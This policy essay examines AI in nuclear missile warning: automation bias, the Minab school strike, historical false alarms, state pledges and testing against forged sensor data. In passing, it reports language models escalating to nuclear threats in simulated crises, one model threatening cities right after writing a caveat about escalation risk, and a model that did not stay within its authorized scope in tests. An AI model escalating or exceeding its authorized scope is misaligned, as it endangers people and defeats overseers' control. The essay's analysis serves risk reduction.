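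Hays blames haste for the USS Vincennes' attack on an Iranian airliner, but according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Ignoring a machine can therefore lead to an unjustified attack as well as a missed threat. In nuclear warning, software might correctly attribute a heat signal to a natural source while frightened officers remain convinced that it came from a missile.

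| What the software reports | If it is right and people reject it | If it is wrong and people accept it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack | They miss a real attack or respond late | They pass a false alarm to the president |
| No attack | They treat a harmless event as an attack | They miss a real attack |

Teaching officers to distrust software in general would reduce the errors in the last column but increase those in the middle one. A test of human oversight needs to count both. It should also include cases where the software gives no advice. The aircraft experiments could not include such cases because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

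### The strike on a school in Minab

The absence of a warning from a machine appears to have mattered on 28 February 2026, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Public knowledge of the findings comes largely from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report other news organizations have summarized.

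The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that commercial satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by around 2017, and a football field and children's markings a year later. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database, so the old label remained. An earlier New York Times report found that targeting officials had used images about seven years old that did not show the school. It is unclear why those images did not show it, since commercial images from 2018 already showed signs of a school.

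Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff organize information and select targets. Officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said some staff at US Central Command relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the attack came to light, the company built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed.

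The officials also blamed haste and cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians. The order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalize targets, and American forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day.

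None of this establishes that an AI chose to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes that point and quotes the head of Central Command as saying that humans kept the final authority over what to strike. The case is relevant to nuclear warning because people made the final decision using wrong information, and some of them apparently took the absence of an alert as a sign that somebody or something had checked it.

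The error did not come from an adversary, and neither did the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo. The database entry was probably accurate when first written. Keeping records current and linked is a separate task from detecting deception, and a state could do one well and the other badly.

Minab also differs from a missile warning in that planners were choosing fixed targets for an attack they intended to make, whereas a warning crew has to decide whether someone else's attack is under way. The officials' accounts show how people can misunderstand what a tool does for them, but not how often this happens or whether a crew that had trained on a warning system for years would make the same mistake.

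### Language models in simulated crises

Officials may also consult language models about what to do in a crisis. Researchers have mostly studied how these models behave when they play the leader. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

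*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, tested newer models in a larger exercise. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

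The widely quoted figure of 95 percent means that in 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on a scale where 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne labels this whole range "tactical nuclear use", but two of the options in it are worded as threats: targeting major cities and demanding surrender, and preparing a strategic strike as a final warning. A game in which a model only made such a threat would still count toward the 95 percent.

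The 95 percent figure also includes some accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which includes threats, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. This happened at least once in 86 percent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The 95 percent is therefore not the share of games in which a model decided to fire a nuclear weapon, which the paper doesn't give. The paper also contains a separate 95 percent figure, for games in which both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts or threats.

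The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities gained much less unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever hesitated would face total annihilation. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests it may come from training or from concern for reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the scoring, a model that made concessions would usually lose ground.

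A further objection is that playing a leader is different from advising one. An adviser has no territory to win and can offer several options, all of which the leader can ignore. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. No people took part in the games, so they cannot show whether an official would have followed a model's advice. This is a good reason not to treat the 95 percent as a forecast of what would happen if governments used AI advisers.

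The models' predictions are more relevant to advice, because a leader would want an adviser to predict the opponent's next move. The models did this every turn, and came within 50 points of the actual move 51 to 66 percent of the time, depending on the model. In 6 to 11 percent of cases their predictions were at least 200 points too low, which could mean predicting a conventional attack when the opponent was about to make a nuclear threat. But the models were predicting one another, and might do better or worse with people.

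One model, GPT-5.2, also behaved differently in games with deadlines. It reached the 450 level in every game with a deadline and in 17 percent of games without one. Payne cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes. Still, a government that tested an advisory model only in unhurried exercises might learn little about the advice the model would give during a missile warning.

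A leader also cannot assume that a sensible explanation leads to a sensible recommendation. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then threatened the opponent's cities on the same turn. An official who read only the explanation might have found the caveat reassuring.

Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that automation can make nuclear threats more convincing, but it does not test whether operators notice a machine's errors. Still, if a threat is more believable when humans have less control over it, a government that wants to intimidate a rival has a reason to weaken the human control it relies on for safety.

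### Designs that could help people notice errors

Software could show users how reliable it is. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Comparable members of the public made almost no distinction. The cadets used the label sensibly, but it did not help them, because the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. Such a label is useful only if it is based on honest testing. Even then, it describes the tool's general reliability, and a good forgery could still get a high confidence score from a reliable tool.

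Explanations may not help much either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its fusion software to show its reasoning, but a warning officer might benefit more from one-click access to the original infrared data and radar track.

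Another option is to withhold the machine's advice until the person has made a judgment. Both aircraft experiments did this, and wrong advice still changed some people's minds. Neither had a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the delay helps. The delay would at least leave a record of the officer's initial judgment, which colleagues could compare with the final report. This would be easy for an intelligence analyst with a day to write an assessment but harder for a warning crew with three minutes, though one crew member could watch the raw sensor display while the others used the software.

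Giving part of the job to a separate team follows the logic of dual phenomenology. NORAD and Strategic Command already make separate confidence reports, but if both crews looked at the same fused picture, their agreement would be worth little more than one report. A separate team would therefore need its own access to the sensor data. None of these studies tested such an arrangement, and Kahn and colleagues list experiments with teams as future work.

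Separate teams also need more people, while militaries buy the software partly to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff saves money and time, but it includes fewer people who might remember that a site had changed or notice that a report looked odd.

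Lyell and Coiera found that people are less complacent with a tool whose accuracy varies, which gives some indirect support for training with planted errors. If a crew reviews 2,000 alerts a year and its software gets one in 10,000 wrong (both figures assumed), the crew would see a genuine error about once every five years, too rarely to practise catching one. Trainers could add 20 planted errors a year in a simulator. They would also need to include correct but surprising alerts, or crews might learn that anything unusual is a test. There is no direct evidence yet that this would work for missile warning.

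The Minab officials' account supports more time more clearly than it supports any other remedy. The experimental evidence is less direct. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have been the cause. Extra time helps only if people use it to consult something the software has not already taken into account. The analyst's note about the Minab site had existed for at least six years, but another hour of planning would have saved the school only if someone had used it to look in the other system.

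## What haste has cost and what delay would cost

Engineers often find the faults in a complex system only after people start using it. A state that adopts AI quickly might therefore discover faults in its warning software during a crisis, while a state that waits has to rely on equipment that is wearing out. Four false alarms, in 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983, offer some evidence about the risks of haste, because the equipment at fault in each case had been in service for less than two years.

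### The Thule radar and the moon

In 1955 the US Air Force proposed a chain of northern radars to detect Soviet missiles, then shelved the idea because of its cost. The Air Force issued a new requirement within weeks of the Soviet Union launching the first satellite in October 1957, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history. The network was supposed to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. Fixed radars would scan for missiles, and movable radars would track them, partly to reduce false alarms. But the Pentagon capped spending, and the first site, at Thule in Greenland, started work with four scanning radars and no tracking radar.

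Thule reached its initial operating capability on 1 October 1960, or a day earlier according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*. On 5 October the moon rose into the radar's view and set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD. The scanning radars had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, and the moon is more than 80 times that distance away. Its echoes took about two and a half seconds to return, and the radar probably matched them to pulses it had only just sent, which made the moon seem much closer than it was.

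NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer had not predicted any points of impact. The official histories do not give the alarm's total length, but the moon took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, longer than the 15 minutes of warning the system was meant to guarantee. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats a popular claim that the radar reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, but neither official history includes that figure.

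Engineers soon stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Vehicles and test equipment near the antennas caused electrical interference, and orbiting satellites set off alarms until engineers modified the system in July 1961. Ray does not say whether a tracking radar would have prevented the moon alarm. Still, the Air Force put the site into service without equipment meant to reduce false alarms and connected it to NORAD's displays almost three months before declaring it ready for manual operation.

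### NORAD's new computers in 1979 and 1980

The next two false alarms came from the same computer system, the 427M, which processed NORAD's warning data and sent the results to other command posts. Hart and Goldwater write that it came online in 1979. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the 427M was five years late and had still not formally reached its initial operating capability. GAO's timetable implies that engineers finished converting the software around September 1979 and then began 26 months of testing.

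On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack to test the 427M computer system somehow sent its data to the live warning displays. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, say that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that story a distortion. NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused the error, and later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

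The displays showed 1,400 missiles, and according to the National Security Archive, NORAD reached its assessment eight minutes after they appeared. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. They checked with the radar sites, which were not detecting an attack. By then ten fighters were taking off, and so was the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

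Robert Gates, who later led the CIA, recounted that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told of 250 missiles in one call and 2,200 in the next. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning President Carter when he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and the numbers do not match those on the displays.

NORAD had recognized the danger of testing on live computers and asked for a separate test system, but it didn't get one because of a "lack of funds", according to the National Security Archive. After the false alarm, the government installed one for $16 million.

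The 1980 alarms began with a faulty chip in the 427M's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. NORAD began investigating but kept using the system.

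*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs the alarm of 3 June. At 2:25 a.m., SAC's display showed two missiles and, seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD reported at 2:28 that no sensor had detected anything, but false numbers continued to appear. At 2:49, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, even though NORAD had judged the information false nine minutes earlier. An airborne command post in the Pacific then took off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false reading.

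To find the fault, NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration while they were still connected to the other command posts. On 6 June the false reports returned, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

Officers at the command posts recognized the error because the sensors showed no missiles and the numbers followed no sensible pattern. Hart and Goldwater conclude that people had corrected the machine, as the system was designed to work. Podvig is less impressed, because the officers had sensor data showing no attack and still followed their checklists, which let the alert continue. He asks readers to imagine an AI-generated assessment in place of the random numbers. It would probably look more coherent, making an error harder to recognize.

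Defense Secretary Harold Brown named two causes besides the chip in *False Alerts* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum to Carter. The software lacked adequate error checks, and NORAD's crew could not see what they were sending to other command posts. Brown wrote that fixing any one of the three problems would have prevented the false alarms or ended them sooner. The system also contained 552 similar circuit boards of commercial rather than military quality, which he considered its main remaining vulnerability.

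### The Oko satellites in 1983

Most of the public evidence about the Soviet false alarm comes from interviews that Stanislav Petrov gave years later. The Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites, on combat duty since 1982, viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's plume would appear against dark space and less reflected sunlight would reach the sensor. On 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and high clouds lined up so that reflected sunlight reached the sensor anyway, and the computer reported one launch and then four more.

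Petrov decided within minutes that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he distrusted the new warning system, Oko. He said the military had put Oko on duty before engineers had fixed its faults. He also said he could be certain the alarm was false only about 23 minutes after it sounded, when no missiles had arrived. Podvig cautions that the familiar story about the five missiles is "a bit more complicated", but the remaining evidence still suggests that Petrov's distrust of a new system helped him.

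### Whether new systems fail most

| False alarm | Time in service | Weakness accepted beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Four or five days | No tracking radar |
| NORAD, November 1979 | About two months after software conversion | Tests on live computers |
| NORAD, June 1980 | About nine months after software conversion | Continued use after the 28 May error |
| Oko, September 1983 | 9 to 21 months | Unfixed faults, according to Petrov |

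The Thule, 427M and Oko warning systems each had their most famous false alarm within their first two years. If a system serves for 20 years and its most famous false alarm is equally likely to happen at any time, the chance of this is one in ten for one system and one in 1,000 for three separate systems. The three cases are still not strong evidence that false alarms tend to come early, because nobody drew them at random from a complete list, and no such list exists. They are well known because they were dramatic and because documents or witnesses became available.

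Older equipment has also caused false alarms. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misread a falling rocket body. The radar belonged to a coastal network that had been partly operational since the late 1960s, according to Wainstein and colleagues. In January 1995, long-established Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that officers briefly feared was an American missile.

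None of the four cases involved learned software, so they also cannot show that it would follow the same pattern. It might not mature as easily. Engineers could fix the moon problem once and leave the radar alone, but they may retrain a model every few months, and each new version could bring new errors. Crews would then never gain years of experience with any one version.

Haste was not the only cause, since the 427M was years late and still had serious faults when it entered service. Hart and Goldwater complained that upgrades to warning systems took five to seven years and that the equipment was usually obsolete before anyone used it. They wanted to exempt warning computers from normal purchasing rules. GAO found that buying the 427M had taken a normal 34 months, but putting it into service was taking about ten years instead of the usual two and a half. It blamed divided management and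 an order to use standard military computers that did not meet NORAD's needs.

Of the purchases, the separate test facility benefited most from speed. Officials approved it in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and it began operating within a year of the November alarm. A government that wants to adopt AI soon could likewise start by quickly buying the equipment and hiring the people needed to test it.

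### Pressure to adopt AI today

The United States is replacing its warning satellites, ground software and command networks at the same time. Tight schedules can encourage managers to leave difficult work until late in a project. GAO (1991) found that the Air Force had postponed some requirements for NORAD's next computers to meet its near-term cost and schedule goals, which increased the risk of later delays. Managers of a modern programme could easily postpone tests with forged inputs, because the software can appear to work perfectly without them.

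Political pressure to adopt AI comes from above the nuclear commands. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively while keeping it secure and reliable. It also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil that December, starting with a Google model. In January 2026, a Pentagon strategy set a goal of making new commercial models available to the military within 30 days of public release.

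By comparison, GAO reported that a typical upgrade of NORAD's computers took 64 months. Five years is too long for software that changes so quickly, but 30 days leaves little time to search for hidden backdoors or compare a model with the people and programs it would assist. The 30-day goal is reasonable for drafting routine documents but would be dangerous as a standard for anything that contributes to a missile warning. These policies do not specifically order the use of AI in nuclear warning. AI is more likely to enter indirectly, through AI-written summaries, as Shanahan fears.

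NORAD's experience with the 427M is also relevant to commercial models, which companies build for a wide range of customers. The standard computers NORAD had to use were not designed for real-time work. NORAD spent almost $3 million a year, nearly a quarter of its software resources, making their software suitable. In 1978 GAO found that NORAD had deferred 49 missile-warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity. Even if a commercial language model is far more capable than anything the military could build itself, it may still need years of work before it is suitable for warning.

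General-purpose agents still have basic problems with control. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that, in internal tests, did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

### Tools for striking missiles before launch

AI may also enter nuclear planning through conventional weapons meant to destroy or disable missiles before they launch. President Trump's January 2025 order for a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, included the ability to defeat missiles before launch. In 2018 Reuters reported that the Pentagon was researching AI to find mobile missile launchers and anticipate launches by North Korea and other countries. South Korea has long planned conventional strikes on North Korean missiles if an attack seems imminent.

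Software that reliably detected a rival preparing its missiles could give leaders far more time than faster processing after a launch would. The warning might come hours in advance, leaving time for diplomacy or for moving forces out of danger.

The danger is greater if leaders use that time to strike first, since a mistaken strike would start the war they were trying to prevent. Dual phenomenology also cannot confirm the software's conclusion before a launch, because there is no plume for a satellite to detect and no missile for radar to track. The software has to infer intent from vehicles, communications and fuelling, all of which an adversary can imitate and any of which may be part of an exercise.

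These tools could also affect nuclear forces without anyone intending it. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so software that searches for conventional launchers may find nuclear ones as well. A state that fears losing its launchers has reason to hide them, give local commanders more authority or fire earlier. No public evidence shows that American nuclear plans already rely on such a tool.

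### Whether waiting is dangerous

The United States had a good reason to hurry in 1960, because it had no other radar that could give comparable warning of a missile attack from the north. An unreliable radar operated by sceptical officers was arguably better than none. Today the country has working satellites and radars, so AI would have to improve on them to justify the same haste.

Old equipment becomes a danger if nobody replaces it. In 1980, NORAD was still using a 20-year-old device as an alternative route for messages. GAO found that NORAD's command centre also needed an uninterruptible power supply for its computers. Satellites are harder to maintain because engineers cannot easily repair them in orbit. Russia's last Oko satellites had stopped working by early 2015, and it did not launch the first replacement, a Tundra satellite, until that November. For most of the year it had to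 rely on ground radars for warning.

None of these problems required machine learning. A state can replace worn-out satellites, computers and power supplies while it continues to test learned software, so an urgent need to modernize is not by itself a reason to adopt AI soon. The argument would be stronger if new sensors produced more data than crews and rule-based programs could handle, because delaying AI might then leave expensive satellites partly unused. A government that makes this claim should be able to show which launches its present software misses or reports too late.

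### What China and Russia are doing

Less is known about Chinese and Russian software than about their satellites and radars. Russia has been building up the Tundra system, and President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China create a missile-warning network. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe new warning satellites, large radars and a move towards launching missiles on warning. Chinese military writers also discuss using AI to speed up command. Hays forecasts more AI in both countries' nuclear systems, but neither government has published enough to establish whether learned software now helps to judge an incoming attack.

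A state that could still retaliate would usually benefit if a rival's warning software improved, because the rival would be less likely to launch by mistake. Leaders understood this during the Cold War. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The following year, journalists asked an American defence official whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one. According to the National Security Archive, the official could not rule it out and hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

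A country does not always benefit when a rival's warning improves. A country that planned to win by surprise attack would lose. The software could also help the rival shoot down missiles. And a rival that became very confident in its warnings might decide to launch on them, which would make any forgery it failed to detect more dangerous.

A rival that detects a forgery may still misread its purpose. Wainstein and colleagues acknowledged that an enemy could spoof or black out the Thule radar and its sister sites, but thought defenders could treat such interference as a possible sign of attack. A Russian or Chinese officer could reason the same way about interference that was caused by a third party or falsely reported by faulty software.

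### Adopting early and adopting late

NORAD could reverse its adoption of the 427M because it had kept a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which it switched to after the second June alarm. In August, Brown told Carter that the more capable 427M would need another three months of work before it could fully return to service. The delay was tolerable because crews could still send warnings without the 427M.

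Early adoption of AI would be similarly reversible only if the older displays still worked, crews still practised with them and someone had the authority to switch back. Reversal becomes much harder once a command has cut the staff who could do the work by hand or shortened its procedures to match the software's speed. Those changes can happen gradually, without anyone deciding to give up the older methods.

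A government can also reverse a decision to wait, but not immediately. Without preparation, it could take years to buy, install and test a system. The government could shorten that period by running the software alongside the existing system without letting it affect warnings. This would also give engineers some of the practical experience that supporters of early adoption want.

Suppose the existing system produces 0.2 serious false alarms a year, and the new one would produce 0.5 a year for its first two years and 0.1 a year after that. If the state adopted the new system immediately, its early faults would cause 0.8 more false alarms over those two years than a mature version would. Each year of waiting would add 0.1 false alarms, because the existing system produces 0.1 more a year than the mature new one. If testing during the wait removed all the early faults, waiting would be worthwhile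 for up to eight years. If testing removed only half, the limit would be four years. Without any testing, even a one-year wait would be a loss, because the state would keep the worse system for longer and then have the same early faults.

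## What states have promised and which precautions are missing

Waiting to adopt AI is worthwhile only if someone uses the time for testing, but the main public pledges by nuclear-armed states do not require testing warning software against deception. The pledges mostly concern the decision to launch and leave governments free to choose how software collects, combines and presents the information behind that decision.

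### Promises of human control

The broadest pledge, and one of the earliest, appears in a 2022 working paper for the review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning ...". The word "informing" extends the promise to people who assess a warning. But the promise is political and has no legal force. It also requires only that people take part, not that their information be genuine.

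When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024). This was a political understanding, not a treaty, and it does not mention warning or intelligence.

The US Congress put related language into section 1638 of its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The section, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, makes it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A statement of policy, even in a statute, is weaker than a specific duty with a deadline or a penalty. The quoted words also apply to what happens after the president has decided, so a crew could satisfy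 them by turning its keys on an order that the president gave because of a forged radar track.

Congress could go further with oversight, reporting requirements and new authorization language for especially sensitive functions, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) suggests. This Federation of American Scientists publication reports on a February meeting of more than 60 specialists.

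In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru (which is separate from the Pravda network), reports that the resolution calls for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. According to the article, no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, and these states objected to vague language that might restrict military development. The article also claims that the resolution "prohibits" AI from starting a strike by itself, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations.

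The term "nuclear command systems" is vague, since it could mean a launch console or every network that feeds one. The nuclear-armed states' own pledges are vague too. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that states broadly agree on human control but have yet to define which actions must remain under it. Some may mean that a person has to approve each action, others that a person watches and can intervene. Governments also define "NC3" differently. In China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and managing forces.

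Countries without nuclear weapons have been more explicit about early warning. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons said AI in "early warning systems" could add to nuclear risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

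### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. According to War on the Rocks (2026), the American account of the agreement promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and an exchange of views by November, while the Chinese account said that AI "must be kept under human control". Neither the dialogue nor the channel came with any means of verification or enforcement. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger its use or what information each side would share.

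In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. That could eventually include tests against deception, but he did not mention warning systems.

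Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This reported agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is also unclear whether officials held the formal exchange due by November or the leaders' conversation replaced it.

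President Putin joined Presidents Trump and Xi for a meeting in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists four subjects in their joint declaration, none of them AI: UN reform, fuel supplies, nuclear risk and the immunity of state officials. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

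The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes those three countries, along with Britain and France, as the five nuclear-weapon states. Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that the five are holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI as part of the treaty's review process. Outsiders cannot tell whether these talks cover warning software.

### What the pledges leave out

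A government could keep all of these promises and still give its leader a forged picture of an attack. AI is increasingly used in the work that comes before a decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret vast streams of data. He did not say that they judge missile warnings, but his statement suggests wider use than Scharre and Depp described in June.

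Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, points out in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the "human in the loop" principle has no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms. He wants nuclear-armed states to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, to effective human control, and to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. But these firebreaks would not stop a president from acting on an AI system's mistake.

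*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes measuring the safety of the whole system instead. Regulators of civil nuclear power judge a plant partly by the calculated chance of a serious accident, and governments could similarly set a maximum acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear launch. Suppose the limit is one launch in 100,000 years. If a false report of an attack reaches the president once in 200 years, and he would launch on one such report in 1,000, the expected rate is one launch in 200,000 years, which is within the limit. A new tool that tripled the number of false reports would raise the rate to one in about 67,000 years, which exceeds the limit.

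This has the advantage of counting every route to a mistaken launch, including those where a person stays in control throughout. But nobody can measure how often a president would launch on a false report. It is also hard to estimate how often an adversary will attempt a deception, because the adversary can choose the moment when the system is weakest. A more practical test for forgeries is how often they get through once sent.

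### Fail-safe reviews and risk frameworks

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, led one for the United States in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in its defence act for fiscal year 2022.

Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) argues that all nuclear-armed states need reviews that account for AI. Williams thinks AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. She also notes that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations,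 and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

A review that followed this advice would start with where AI is already in use, including intelligence and cyber operations outside NC3. Reviewers with access to classified systems could then trace one false report from its source to the president, recording where software changes it and where a person could stop it. This is close to the map of influences that Shanahan wants. The main weakness is that a review every few years could miss a model that the military replaces every few months.

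A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a framework for assessing the risks of individual AI tools before the military relies on them. Strategic Command would write the guidance with two Pentagon policy offices, the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then assess the tools. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements for nuclear weapons, so that the council would consider AI risks when making decisions on modernization.

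The assessments would have three parts. Testers would measure how often a model invents content, using data like those it would handle in service. They would observe operators using the tool in realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. And they would attack the system to find out how the software and its operators respond.

The memo comes closer than any of the pledges to requiring tests against deception, but it describes simulating "a range of known attacks", and a capable adversary would look for a new one. It also gives Strategic Command a leading role in assessing tools that the command itself wants to use. An outside team should design some of the forgeries and keep them secret from both the command and the supplier until the test.

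The February meeting's report adds useful requirements, including tests for false alarms, deliberate manipulation and model drift, which is a decline in performance as conditions change. It also warns that a tool introduced for a minor task can gradually come to be used for more dangerous ones. To prevent this, agencies would need new tests, a new review and new authorization before changing a tool's function.

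### Testing a tool that combines satellite, radar and public reports

A government might want software that combines infrared satellite data, radar tracks and open-source reports into one picture for a missile-warning crew. Avin and Amadae would exclude this software if it used machine learning. A government that still wanted it could remove one danger by having the software calculate two separate scores, the first estimating whether the sensors have detected a missile and the second assessing what public reports suggest about the other side's intentions. No press report should be able to change the first score.

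The table lists tests that such a tool should pass before a crew relies on it. The tests draw on the Federation's proposals and on past false alarms.

| Test | What the testers do | The tool fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Real launches | Replay recorded launches and simulated attacks, including unfamiliar missiles | Crews miss more launches, or recognize them later, than crews without the tool |
| Harmless events | Replay false tracks, equipment faults and missile tests | Crews report more false attacks than they do now |
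| One forged sensor | Forge the infrared or radar data and leave the other genuine | The tool hides the disagreement in a combined score |
| Two forged feeds | Change both sets of data after they leave the sensors | The crew cannot find the mismatch with the sensor sites' records in time |
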